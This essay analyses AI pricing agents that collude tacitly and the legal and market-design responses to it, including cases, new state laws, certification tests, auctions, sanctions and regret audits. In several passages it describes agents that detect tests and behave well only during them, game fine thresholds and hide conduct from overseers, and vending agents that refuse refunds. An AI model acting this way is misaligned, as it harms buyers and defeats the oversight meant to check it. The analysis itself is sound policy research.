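*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* presents its experiment on unequal data as support for the theory behind the RealPage case. But most of the prices hidden from one seller in the experiment would be public in a real market, so the experiment better supports a remedy stricter than the one RealPage accepted.

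EU law may more easily reach coordination through a shared provider. In the *Eturas* case (2016), the administrator of a booking system used by Lithuanian travel agencies sent them a message about capping discounts at 3% and changed the system to apply the cap. The Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice, even if they had never spoken to one another, unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting. That presumption depended on the agencies knowing of a message, and two agents that adjust to each other's prices may never send one.

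### Predicting rivals and learning without help

Project Nessie was an Amazon pricing program that, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), predicted where other online shops would follow a price rise. For example, if Amazon raised a price from $20 to $22 and the others followed, Nessie kept the price at $22. The FTC alleges that the program earned Amazon more than $1 billion. Amazon has said that Nessie was meant to stop price-matching from driving prices unsustainably low, and that the company dropped it years ago.

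In this account, the other shops agreed to nothing and may not have known that Nessie existed. The FTC, which sued in September 2023, therefore relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition" even without an agreement. In September 2024 a judge refused to dismiss the Nessie claim, and the court later scheduled the trial for February 2027. A win for the FTC would show that US law can reach a firm that deliberately exploits its rivals' predictable reactions. It would do less to show that the law can reach an owner who told an agent to maximise profit and never knew how it did so.

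When agents learn to charge high prices on their own, there is usually no agreement to find. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors say that a firm is still liable for illegal pricing when an algorithm chose the price. The firm controls the algorithm much as it controls an employee. The guidelines therefore settle who is liable for an infringement, but not whether tacit collusion between algorithms is one. In a 2018 working paper, the CMA thought that competitors using the same provider posed the most immediate risk. Both documents came before companies began to hand pricing to language-model agents on any scale. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* notes that a senior US Justice Department official has more recently warned of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement".

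### The new laws in California and New York

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, bans using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an anticompetitive agreement, and it bans coercing anyone to adopt the prices that one recommends. The term covers any method that two or more parties use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices or other terms. The law also makes cases easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. To win, they still have to prove an agreement, unless they are suing over coercion.

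New York's law, which took effect on 15 December 2025, goes further but covers only rented housing. It applies to software that collects rental prices or similar data from two or more landlords or managers, processes the data and recommends rents or lease terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on such a recommendation can break the law even if they have no agreement with another landlord. The data doesn't have to be private, so the law might apply to a landlord's own agent that reads competitors' public listings. If so, it would also cover an agent that reads those listings to undercut the competitors.

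### A licence for pricing agents

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes to stop looking for agreements among reasoning agents and test their behaviour instead. The default assumption would be that such agents collude. A firm would need a certificate before it let one make decisions that affect a market. The paper leaves the full test to later work but sets out what it should involve:

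1. The examiners keep the test markets off the public internet and change them often, so that developers can't train for them.
2. They judge an agent by its prices and profits and ignore its stated reasons.
3. To pass, the agent has to price sensibly near the competitive level. An agent that earns no extra profit because it charges absurdly high prices fails.
4. The agent faces copies of itself as well as opponents known to collude or to compete.
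5. The certificate covers one fixed prompt template. Extra instructions or further training void it, much as modifying a car can void its warranty.

The proposal doesn't say who would run the tests or what they would cost. Computing is probably the smaller expense. Each result in the paper's experiments came from 20 runs of 300 rounds with two sellers, or 12,000 pricing decisions. Testing at that scale against ten kinds of opponent at five price levels would take 600,000 decisions, or $6,000 at one cent each. Repeating the test whenever a shop rewords its prompt would be a much greater burden, especially for small shops. A certificate for a model in general would be cheaper but mean less, because rewording the prompt can change prices a lot.

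An agent might also recognise the test and compete only during it. The paper compares this to Volkswagen's cars, which had low emissions in tests but not on the road. It suggests that examiners look inside the model for signs that it has detected the test, but they would need access that developers may not want to give.

Passing a simulated test also doesn't guarantee that an agent will compete in a real market. The examiners can calculate the competitive price in a simulation because they wrote its demand formula, but nobody knows the formula for a real shop. Certification could still screen out the worst agents.

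### The case against new rules

Critics can fairly call the case for presuming collusion weak. The paper's main evidence comes from a small model, and GPT-5.4 behaved much better in the paper's tests. Laboratory cartels also tend to weaken when agents differ in patience or data, and few of the prompted models researchers have tested punish price cuts. The paper argues that real markets can also make collusion easier, because the same firms meet for years and demand follows predictable seasons. That is a better reason to test agents in realistic markets than to assume that every reasoning agent colludes.

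A deeper dispute is over why the law tolerates tacit collusion. According to the paper, it does so because people find such collusion hard to sustain, and that reason disappears once agents make it easy. But the petrol station example suggests a different reason, which is that a court can't sensibly order a person to ignore a rival's price. Agents change that too, because an owner can cut software off from rivals' prices, though an agent that can't see those prices can't deliberately undercut them either.

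Existing law also has tools that don't depend on an agreement. Authorities can block a merger that would make tacit collusion easier, and *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* suggests they should check whether it would leave the remaining sellers with more similar pricing goals. The FTC can act under Section 5. EU law forbids firms to abuse a dominant position, which several firms can sometimes hold together. These tools are slow, though, and suit a few large firms better than thousands of small shops with similar agents.

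Banning high prices, whatever their cause, would punish a lot of lawful conduct, though it would be simpler. Suppose agents collude in 5 of 100 markets, and a price test flags 80% of those but also 10% of the other 95, where prices are high because of scarce supply or a popular product. The test would flag 4 colluding markets and 9 or 10 innocent ones. It would be useful for deciding where to investigate, but treating a flag as proof of guilt would be wrong about 70% of the time.

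### When a platform and its sellers exploit the same buyer

The sellers in these cases compete with one another, but *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) describes a harm involving a shopping platform and the sellers on it. Customers send AI agents to shop for them, and those agents have biases. In an earlier test, Claude Sonnet 4 chose products from the top half of a list 77% of the time. The platform controls the order of the list and the sellers the product descriptions, and each can learn by trial and error what makes the agents buy.

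Affonso simulated one platform, six sellers and one shopping agent. The platform and the sellers used Q-learning, while the shopping agent followed a formula with fixed biases. The measure of consumer benefit is the quality of the chosen product minus its price:

| Who learns | Change in consumer benefit |
|---|---|
| Only the sellers | +9.6% |
| Only the platform | −27.0% |
| Both | −37.1% |

If the separate effects added up, the loss with both learning would be 17.4%. The actual loss is more than twice that because the effect of the sellers' learning depends on how the platform ranks products. When the platform ranks by quality, sellers of better products earn more and can spend more on their descriptions, so persuasive descriptions tend to belong to good products. When it ranks only by what sellers pay, the seller of a poor product can buy the top place and use a persuasive description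 to sell it. In runs with a fixed ranking rule, the sellers' learning helped consumers even when payments made up two-thirds of the ranking, and harmed them only when quality counted for nothing.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the assumed biases. Position bias alone accounted for a loss of 29.4%, and newer shopping agents may have less of it. The name is also debatable. Affonso's platform and sellers profit from the same weakness but don't watch or respond to one another, so this isn't tacit collusion in the usual sense.

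Affonso is right that a search for collusion would probably miss this. The platform and the sellers have contracts, but a contract to pay for a better position isn't an agreement to exploit a biased shopper. Consumer law may work better. EU rules already require platforms to disclose paid placement in search results, but a label written for people doesn't help much if the agent reads it and still picks the top product.

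### Who pays when everyone was careful?

Suppose every shop tested its agent, gave it lawful instructions and checked its prices, and customers still overpaid because of how the agents reacted to one another. Customers suing for negligence would normally have to show that a particular shop was careless and that its carelessness caused their loss. What counts as careful can change, though. An owner in 2015 could hardly have known that two pricing programs might raise margins together, but one who has read the German study has some reason to check what happens to margins after a competitor adopts similar software.

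Causation gets harder to prove as the number of agents grows. With two competing petrol stations, as in the German study, neither owner can say that margins would have risen without its own software. If thousands of savings agents sell at the same moment and the market falls, each owner can truthfully say that the market would have fallen without their agent's sale. Courts can handle several causes that would each have been enough alone, but their methods work best with a few defendants, such as two people whose fires merge and burn down a house.

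Strict liability, which makes a party pay without proof of fault, would avoid the argument about care. In the payoff table from the first section, each seller gains 4 when both move to the high price, and customers lose 12. If each seller always had to pay half of that loss, it would pay 6 to gain 4 and would rather compete. If courts caught only half of all cases, the expected payment would fall to 3 and the high price would be profitable again. Tripling the damages, as US antitrust law does, would raise each payment to 18, and a 23% chance of being caught would be enough to deter the sellers. But a court would have to estimate the customers' loss, which means knowing what the competitive price would have been. A court that mistook a price rise caused by higher costs for collusion would also make an innocent seller pay.

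The developer could be liable instead. The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects on it of other products that people can be expected to use with it. This comes close to making developers liable for interactions between products. But the directive covers only injuries, damaged property and lost data, so people who paid too much rent could not claim under it.

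It would make sense to hold liable whoever could have seen the whole pattern and stopped it. RealPage was in that position because it served many competing landlords. When shops run separate agents from different developers, the only company that sees all their prices may be the marketplace where they sell. If the marketplace takes a percentage of each sale, it may earn more when prices are high.

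## Which rules hold up when agents interact?

A marketplace that sees every seller's price also decides how its sellers compete, so it can do more than detect high prices. Like any rule-maker, it can change the game, the agents or what gets monitored. Stock exchanges are a well-measured example of a game that rewards the wrong thing.

### A race won by millionths of a second

Most exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a dealer offers to sell a share at 100, and public news then makes it worth 101. The trader whose buy order arrives first gains 1, and everyone else gets nothing. The traders all have the same information, so they compete on speed.

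These races are hard to measure because an order that arrives too late leaves no trace in ordinary market data. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used records from the London Stock Exchange that included the failed attempts, about 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015. For the 100 largest companies, they found:

- about 537 races per share per day, or roughly one a minute
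- a typical winning margin of 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second)
- 22% of all trading volume taking place in races
- an average prize of about £2
- six firms winning 82% of the races.

Dealers recover their losses by charging everyone slightly more to trade. This adds only about 50p per £10,000 traded, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that removing the races would make trading 17% cheaper. They estimate that winning the races is worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, though this is a rough extrapolation from one exchange in 2015. Firms also spend heavily on microwave links and faster hardware, and if they all speed up equally, the same firms win as before.

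Cramton, Budish and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose that exchanges collect orders and hold an auction at short intervals, such as every tenth of a second, with one price for everyone who trades. Suppose trader A's orders take 100 microseconds to reach the exchange and trader B's take 105. Under continuous trading, A wins every race between them. With 537 races a day worth £2 each, A earns £1,074 a day from one company's shares, and B could take all of it by becoming six microseconds faster.

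With auctions a tenth of a second (100,000 microseconds) apart, A's lead matters only if the news breaks between 100 and 105 microseconds before an auction, which happens one time in 20,000. That cuts the value of A's lead to about 5p a day. When both orders arrive in time, the traders have to outbid each other, which pushes the price towards 101 and leaves little profit for either.

A few firms that bid against each other hundreds of times a day might learn to keep their bids low, as GPT-4 agents did in the bidding experiment. But the dealer would usually have time to withdraw its old offer before the auction, so the bidders would seldom have much to share. The design therefore doesn't depend entirely on the bidders competing.

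Auctions have drawbacks too. Prices elsewhere can move while an investor waits for an auction, and dealers may still charge more if they suspect some bidders have private information. Budish, Cramton and Shim argued in a letter to the US futures regulator that auctions would also make small flash crashes less likely, because more orders would be waiting near the current price. Aquilina and colleagues' 17% saving is also a prediction, calculated rather than measured after auctions were introduced.

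### When does a trading halt help?

A halt stops all trading for a while, and it prevents a crash only if something changes before trading resumes. In the market where each 1% fall triggers sales that push the price down by another 0.9%, a 1% shock grows to 10%. Suppose the exchange halts trading after five rounds of further selling, when the price is down 4.7%. If enough buyers return during the halt that each 1% fall then leads to only another 0.5%, the total fall will be 5.3%. If the agents resume with the same rules and no new buyers, it will still reach 10%.

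A halt that everyone expects can also speed up selling. If trading stops at a 5% fall, an agent that doesn't want to be stuck with its shares has a reason to sell at 4%.

Gradual measures might reduce that incentive. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal by Google DeepMind researchers, suggests starting with higher fees or request limits for the agents causing the trouble, and pausing all non-essential activity only as a last resort. A sudden rise in transactions between agents or one group taking over a shared resource could trigger these measures. After a halt, overseers would have to identify the problem before activity fully resumed. This would take time, but restarting the same agents under the same conditions might only delay the crash.

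### Giving the best place to the seller that cuts its price

Online marketplaces can reward undercutting by choosing which sellers customers see first. With the payoffs from the first section (10 a round while prices are high, 15 for undercutting and 6 in a price war), undercutting doesn't pay if the seller's discount factor is at least 5/9. If the marketplace moves the undercutter to the top of the page for one round, raising the payoff for undercutting from 15 to 20, the threshold rises to (20 − 10)/(20 − 6), or about 0.71. Sellers more patient than that would still keep their prices high.

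A stronger rule could keep the undercutter at the top for as long as it doesn't raise its price, even if its rival matches the cut. Suppose the undercutter then earns 11 a round in the price war and its rival earns 1, instead of 6 each. The undercutter gets 15 once and 11 in every later round, which beats 10 a round however patient it is. The rival might be able to win back the top place with a much lower price, but that would also benefit customers.

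Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied marketplace rules that give more exposure to sellers who cut their prices. In theory, such rules can help customers a great deal even if sellers are infinitely patient and trying to collude, and the marketplace needs little information to apply them. In simulations with AI pricing programs, they found that the marketplace might need rules that consider past behaviour and treat sellers unequally. Rules that did this prevented the programs from taking turns at winning customers and splitting the profit.

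They also found that the marketplace itself can benefit, which makes it more likely to adopt such a rule. A marketplace that charges a 10% fee earns $200 from 100 sales at $20. If the price falls to $17, it needs 118 sales to earn as much. That increase in sales is plausible for a product that people buy more of when its price falls, but less so for one they need at any price.

Ranking sellers by price alone could start a different race to the bottom. The vending-machine agents that refused refunds saved money, and a seller that did the same could undercut an honest one and rank first. The marketplace could avoid this by also ranking sellers on unpaid refunds and complaints.

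### A written ban and a published system of fines

Bans and fines leave the market's basic rules alone and attach consequences to what agents do. In the two-product market of *Institutional AI*, a written ban did little to stop firms from dividing the market, while a published system of sanctions made severe division rare. The sanctions worked as follows:

1. Before the game began, the researchers fixed a public document listing every status a firm could have, what would change that status and what the penalties were.
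2. Each round, a program looked for four signs in the production figures: firms changing their output together, firms making nearly equal amounts for several rounds, one firm dominating a product, and firms specialising.
3. A firm that showed these signs received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and finally a suspension.
4. Every round, a notice told each firm its own status, its rival's status and how to recover.
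5. A firm that spread its production more evenly for two rounds could earn a credit that reduced its fines.

The division score in the table runs from 0 to 4, and the last column is the two firms' average total profit over a run.

| Rules | Division score | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 79,829 |
| Written ban | 3.0 | 76,711 |
| Published sanctions | 1.8 | 66,815 |

Across 90 runs, the system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Only nine runs had none of these.

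The paper's explanation also applies to agents hiding from an overseer. A fine deters them if its size multiplied by the chance of being fined is at least the gain from colluding. With the costs in this market, a firm earns about 1,444 a round under competition and would earn 1,800 if each firm monopolised its cheaper product, a gain of 356. A fine of 35% of 1,800 is 630, so it deters the firm if the chance of being fined is at least about 56%. With a fine of 100%, a chance of about 20% is enough. The program had exact production figures, so it could detect most violations.

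Firms lost nothing by ignoring the written ban, although it mentioned possible monitoring. Its instructions also conflicted, because firms were supposed to maximise their own profit but were forbidden to specialise in what they could make most cheaply. Bans don't always fail. GPT-5.4 kept to the competitive price under one, although it also started at that price.

The comparison doesn't separate the improvement due to the fines from that due to the notices. Cahyono's agents mostly ignored a deduction until a message named the violation, so the notices may matter as much as the fines.

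The profit figures add to the doubt about whether dividing the market had hurt customers. Without any rules, the two firms together earned 79,829 in runs that lasted at least 25 rounds. Under competition they would have earned about 2,889 a round, or about 72,200 over 25 rounds. They therefore earned at most 11% more than under competition, while two real monopolies would have earned 25% more. The sanctions clearly changed what the firms produced, but some of that change may have been wasteful, because each unit a firm shifts to its higher-cost product costs an extra 10 to make.

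Agents might also learn to satisfy the measure without competing. To recover from a fine, a firm had to bring a standard index of concentration down to 0.65. In a market of two firms, the leader can meet that threshold with about 77% of a product's sales, compared with 64% under competition. The researchers acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage this kind of gaming.

### Designing a whole economy for agents

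Two DeepMind proposals would build such controls into the places where agents trade. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a "sandbox economy", a set of digital markets with a controlled boundary between agents and the human economy. Agents might use their own currency, so that a crash among them would do less damage outside. A completely sealed economy would be useless, but each connection to the human economy is also a way for problems to spread. No single company controls how open the boundary is, and a company that connected its agents more freely than others might gain customers while everyone shared the risk.

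The same proposal would give every user's agent an equal budget to bid for shared resources such as computing time. If two assistants want the same holiday flat, one can give way in return for currency and later spend it on something its user wants more. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a more capable agent may still bid better, and that people without agents would need some other way to have their preferences counted.

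*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes several layers of protection. Each agent would have a permanent identity linked to a legal owner and would leave a deposit before taking on risky work. A log that nobody can alter would record its actions. Safety certificates would let careful agents charge more, so the cost of safety checks wouldn't drive them out of business. Agents would also pay for harm they cause others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with near-duplicates would pay a higher fee than one that added something new.

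Small fees could have discouraged excessive requests in Anthropic's job queue, where one run had about 20,500 requests for every accepted job. At a hundredth of a cent per request, that many requests would have cost about $2.05, while an agent that asked ten times would have paid a tenth of a cent.

Tomašev and colleagues would hide monitoring details from agents to make gaming harder, while *Institutional AI* publishes its whole system. Agents can respond only to penalties they know about, but if they know exactly where a threshold is, they can aim just below it. A rule-maker could therefore publish the forbidden conduct and the penalties but keep the detection thresholds secret.

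Both DeepMind papers are proposals, and *Institutional AI* tested only a small part of what they recommend: sanctions based on public evidence, but not separate currencies, deposits or fees for harm. Layered protection also depends on the layers failing independently, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. The layers are unlikely to do so if they all rely on copies of one model to judge agents' conduct.

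### Auditing a seller's own records

A competition authority that can't redesign a market can still examine what a seller's agent did there. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit based on the no-swap-regret condition. A seller passes if, with its rivals' prices unchanged, it would have earned little more by replacing every use of any one price with another.

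The auditor needs to know how customers would have responded to other prices, so the algorithm must try a range of prices and record the results. Hartline and colleagues show that a good pricing algorithm can do this at little cost. The auditor doesn't need to read the algorithm's code. Because the data come from real sales, the algorithm can't pass by behaving well only when it recognises a test.

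In one example, two sellers have costs of 0.10 and 0.20, and each customer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. Competition leads to prices of about 0.50 and 0.55, and collusion to about 0.60 and 0.66. While the second seller charges 0.66, the first earns about 0.171 per customer by charging 0.60, but would earn 0.177 by charging 0.52. An auditor who knew the first seller's cost would notice that it could earn 3.6% more profit.

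An auditor who didn't know the first seller's cost might be fooled, because 0.60 would be the seller's best price if its cost were 0.26 instead of 0.10. The audit fails only sellers whose prices no plausible cost could justify. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) improves the test but shows that an algorithm can still pass by acting as if its costs were higher. A seller can also pass by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less.

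A price war makes it harder for sellers to pretend their costs are high, because a cost that justifies the earlier high price would usually be too high to justify the price during the war. But if the threat of a war works, sellers may never have to start one. Some marketplaces ask sellers for their costs so they can recommend prices, and Hartline and colleagues suggest holding those sellers to the costs they report. The marketplace could check those costs against invoices.

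If costs are known, the audit would catch agents that punish undercutting and also those that keep their prices high by mistake, which a search for threats would miss. The weaker no-regret condition isn't enough for auditors, though. Hartline and colleagues show that a rival can steer a seller's algorithm that meets only this condition towards high prices, as in collusion without threats.

A seller can pass the audit whatever its rivals do, which makes it easier to tell a firm what it should have done instead. The petrol station owner doesn't cut the price because the station across the road would match it. That owner could fail the audit, because a cut would have raised profits if the other station's price had stayed the same. To comply with an order to pass, the owner would therefore have to respond to the prices rivals actually charge and ignore how they might react. It would be strange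 to demand this of a person, but a programmer could follow the instruction.

### Can training make agents cooperate only when they should?

Training two agents to care about each other's payoff protects the lake but also keeps prices high. Developers could instead train them to care about everyone their choices affect. Suppose customers lose 12 when both sellers charge the high price and 4 when only one does. Each seller counts its own payoff in full and gives two-thirds weight to the other seller's payoff and to the customers' losses. Seller A then values its options as follows:

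| | B keeps its price high | B undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its price high | 8.7 | 9.3 |
| A undercuts | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Seller A undercuts no matter what B does, and B undercuts no matter what A does, for the same reason. On the lake, by contrast, outsiders gain when the boats hold back. If those gains are also 12 and 4, the same weights lead both boats to hold back.

However, the agents need information about how their choices affect outsiders, which they can't get from their own profits. In some cases, a small error in that information would also change an agent's choice. If A estimated that customers lost less than 3 when one seller charged the high price, it would keep its own price high while B undercut it.

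Li and Shirado's results show that general training can change how much agents cooperate, but they don't show that it teaches agents when cooperation harms others. *Institutional AI* suggests training agents on the sanctions, either by having them imitate firms that followed the rules or by rewarding profit after fines. The researchers haven't tested this, and it conflicts with the advice to keep an overseer's verdicts out of training. An agent trained on fines might learn to compete, or it might only learn to avoid fines by stopping at 77% of sales. If it did learn to compete, it might also compete over a shared lake, where agents need to cooperate.

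A developer who doesn't know what job an agent will have could train it to find out who its actions would affect and to ask a person when that is unclear. The newer Claude models that stopped fighting over a program and asked for instructions show that agents can do this at least some of the time. A pricing agent can't ask before every sale, but its owner could tell it once that the other sellers are competitors.

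### Which remedies suit both a market and a lake?

A rule-maker who oversees both needs to know whether a remedy pushes agents towards a particular kind of behaviour or can serve either goal:

| Remedy | Where agents should compete | Where agents should hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Auctions or lotteries at intervals | Reward better prices instead of speed | Remove the reward for asking faster |
| Verified identities | Stop sellers from escaping penalties | Stop users from claiming several shares |
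| Records that only an overseer sees | Help to detect cartels | Help to detect overuse |
| Records that everyone sees | Help cartels notice undercutting | Help users notice overuse |
| Regret audits | Discourage high prices | Discourage restraint |
| Prominence for price-cutters | Rewards undercutting | Could reward careless overproduction |
| Training to help other agents | Can keep prices high | Can protect the resource |

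The first three can help in both settings. For example, the system behind Anthropic's job queue could collect requests for one second and then draw lots, with one entry per agent. An agent would gain nothing by asking 30 times, whether it was selfish or not. But the system would need to verify identities, because an agent with 30 accounts would have 30 entries.

Sanctions can also serve either purpose if the rule-maker targets the right conduct. A fine for exceeding a fishing quota protects the lake, and a fine for restricting output protects customers.

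Regret audits penalize agents for holding back when they could have earned more, which helps against collusion in a market but would do harm on a shared lake. If two fishing boats hold back and earn 10 each, both would fail the audit because either could have earned 15 by taking more. A rule that forced them to pass would empty the lake.

Making records public involves a similar trade-off. Public catch records let fishing crews respond when one boat takes too much, but public price records also let shops in a cartel respond when one undercuts the others. If only an overseer sees the records, they no longer help the cartel, but the overseer has to police the fishing because the crews can't police one another.

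The hardest cases involve both a market and a shared resource. The five boats on the lake also sell their fish, and they can take 50 tons a month without reducing the stock. Suppose fish sells for 30 a ton when they land 50 tons and 40 a ton when they land 40. By leaving ten tons in the water, they earn 1,600 instead of 1,500. They could call this conservation, but the lake can hold only 100 tons of fish and would be full again the next month either way. A catch limit wouldn't stop them from holding back fish, since they would be well below the limit. The regulator would also have to notice that the boats were leaving part of their quota unused, and check whether they were doing it to protect the stock or to raise the price.
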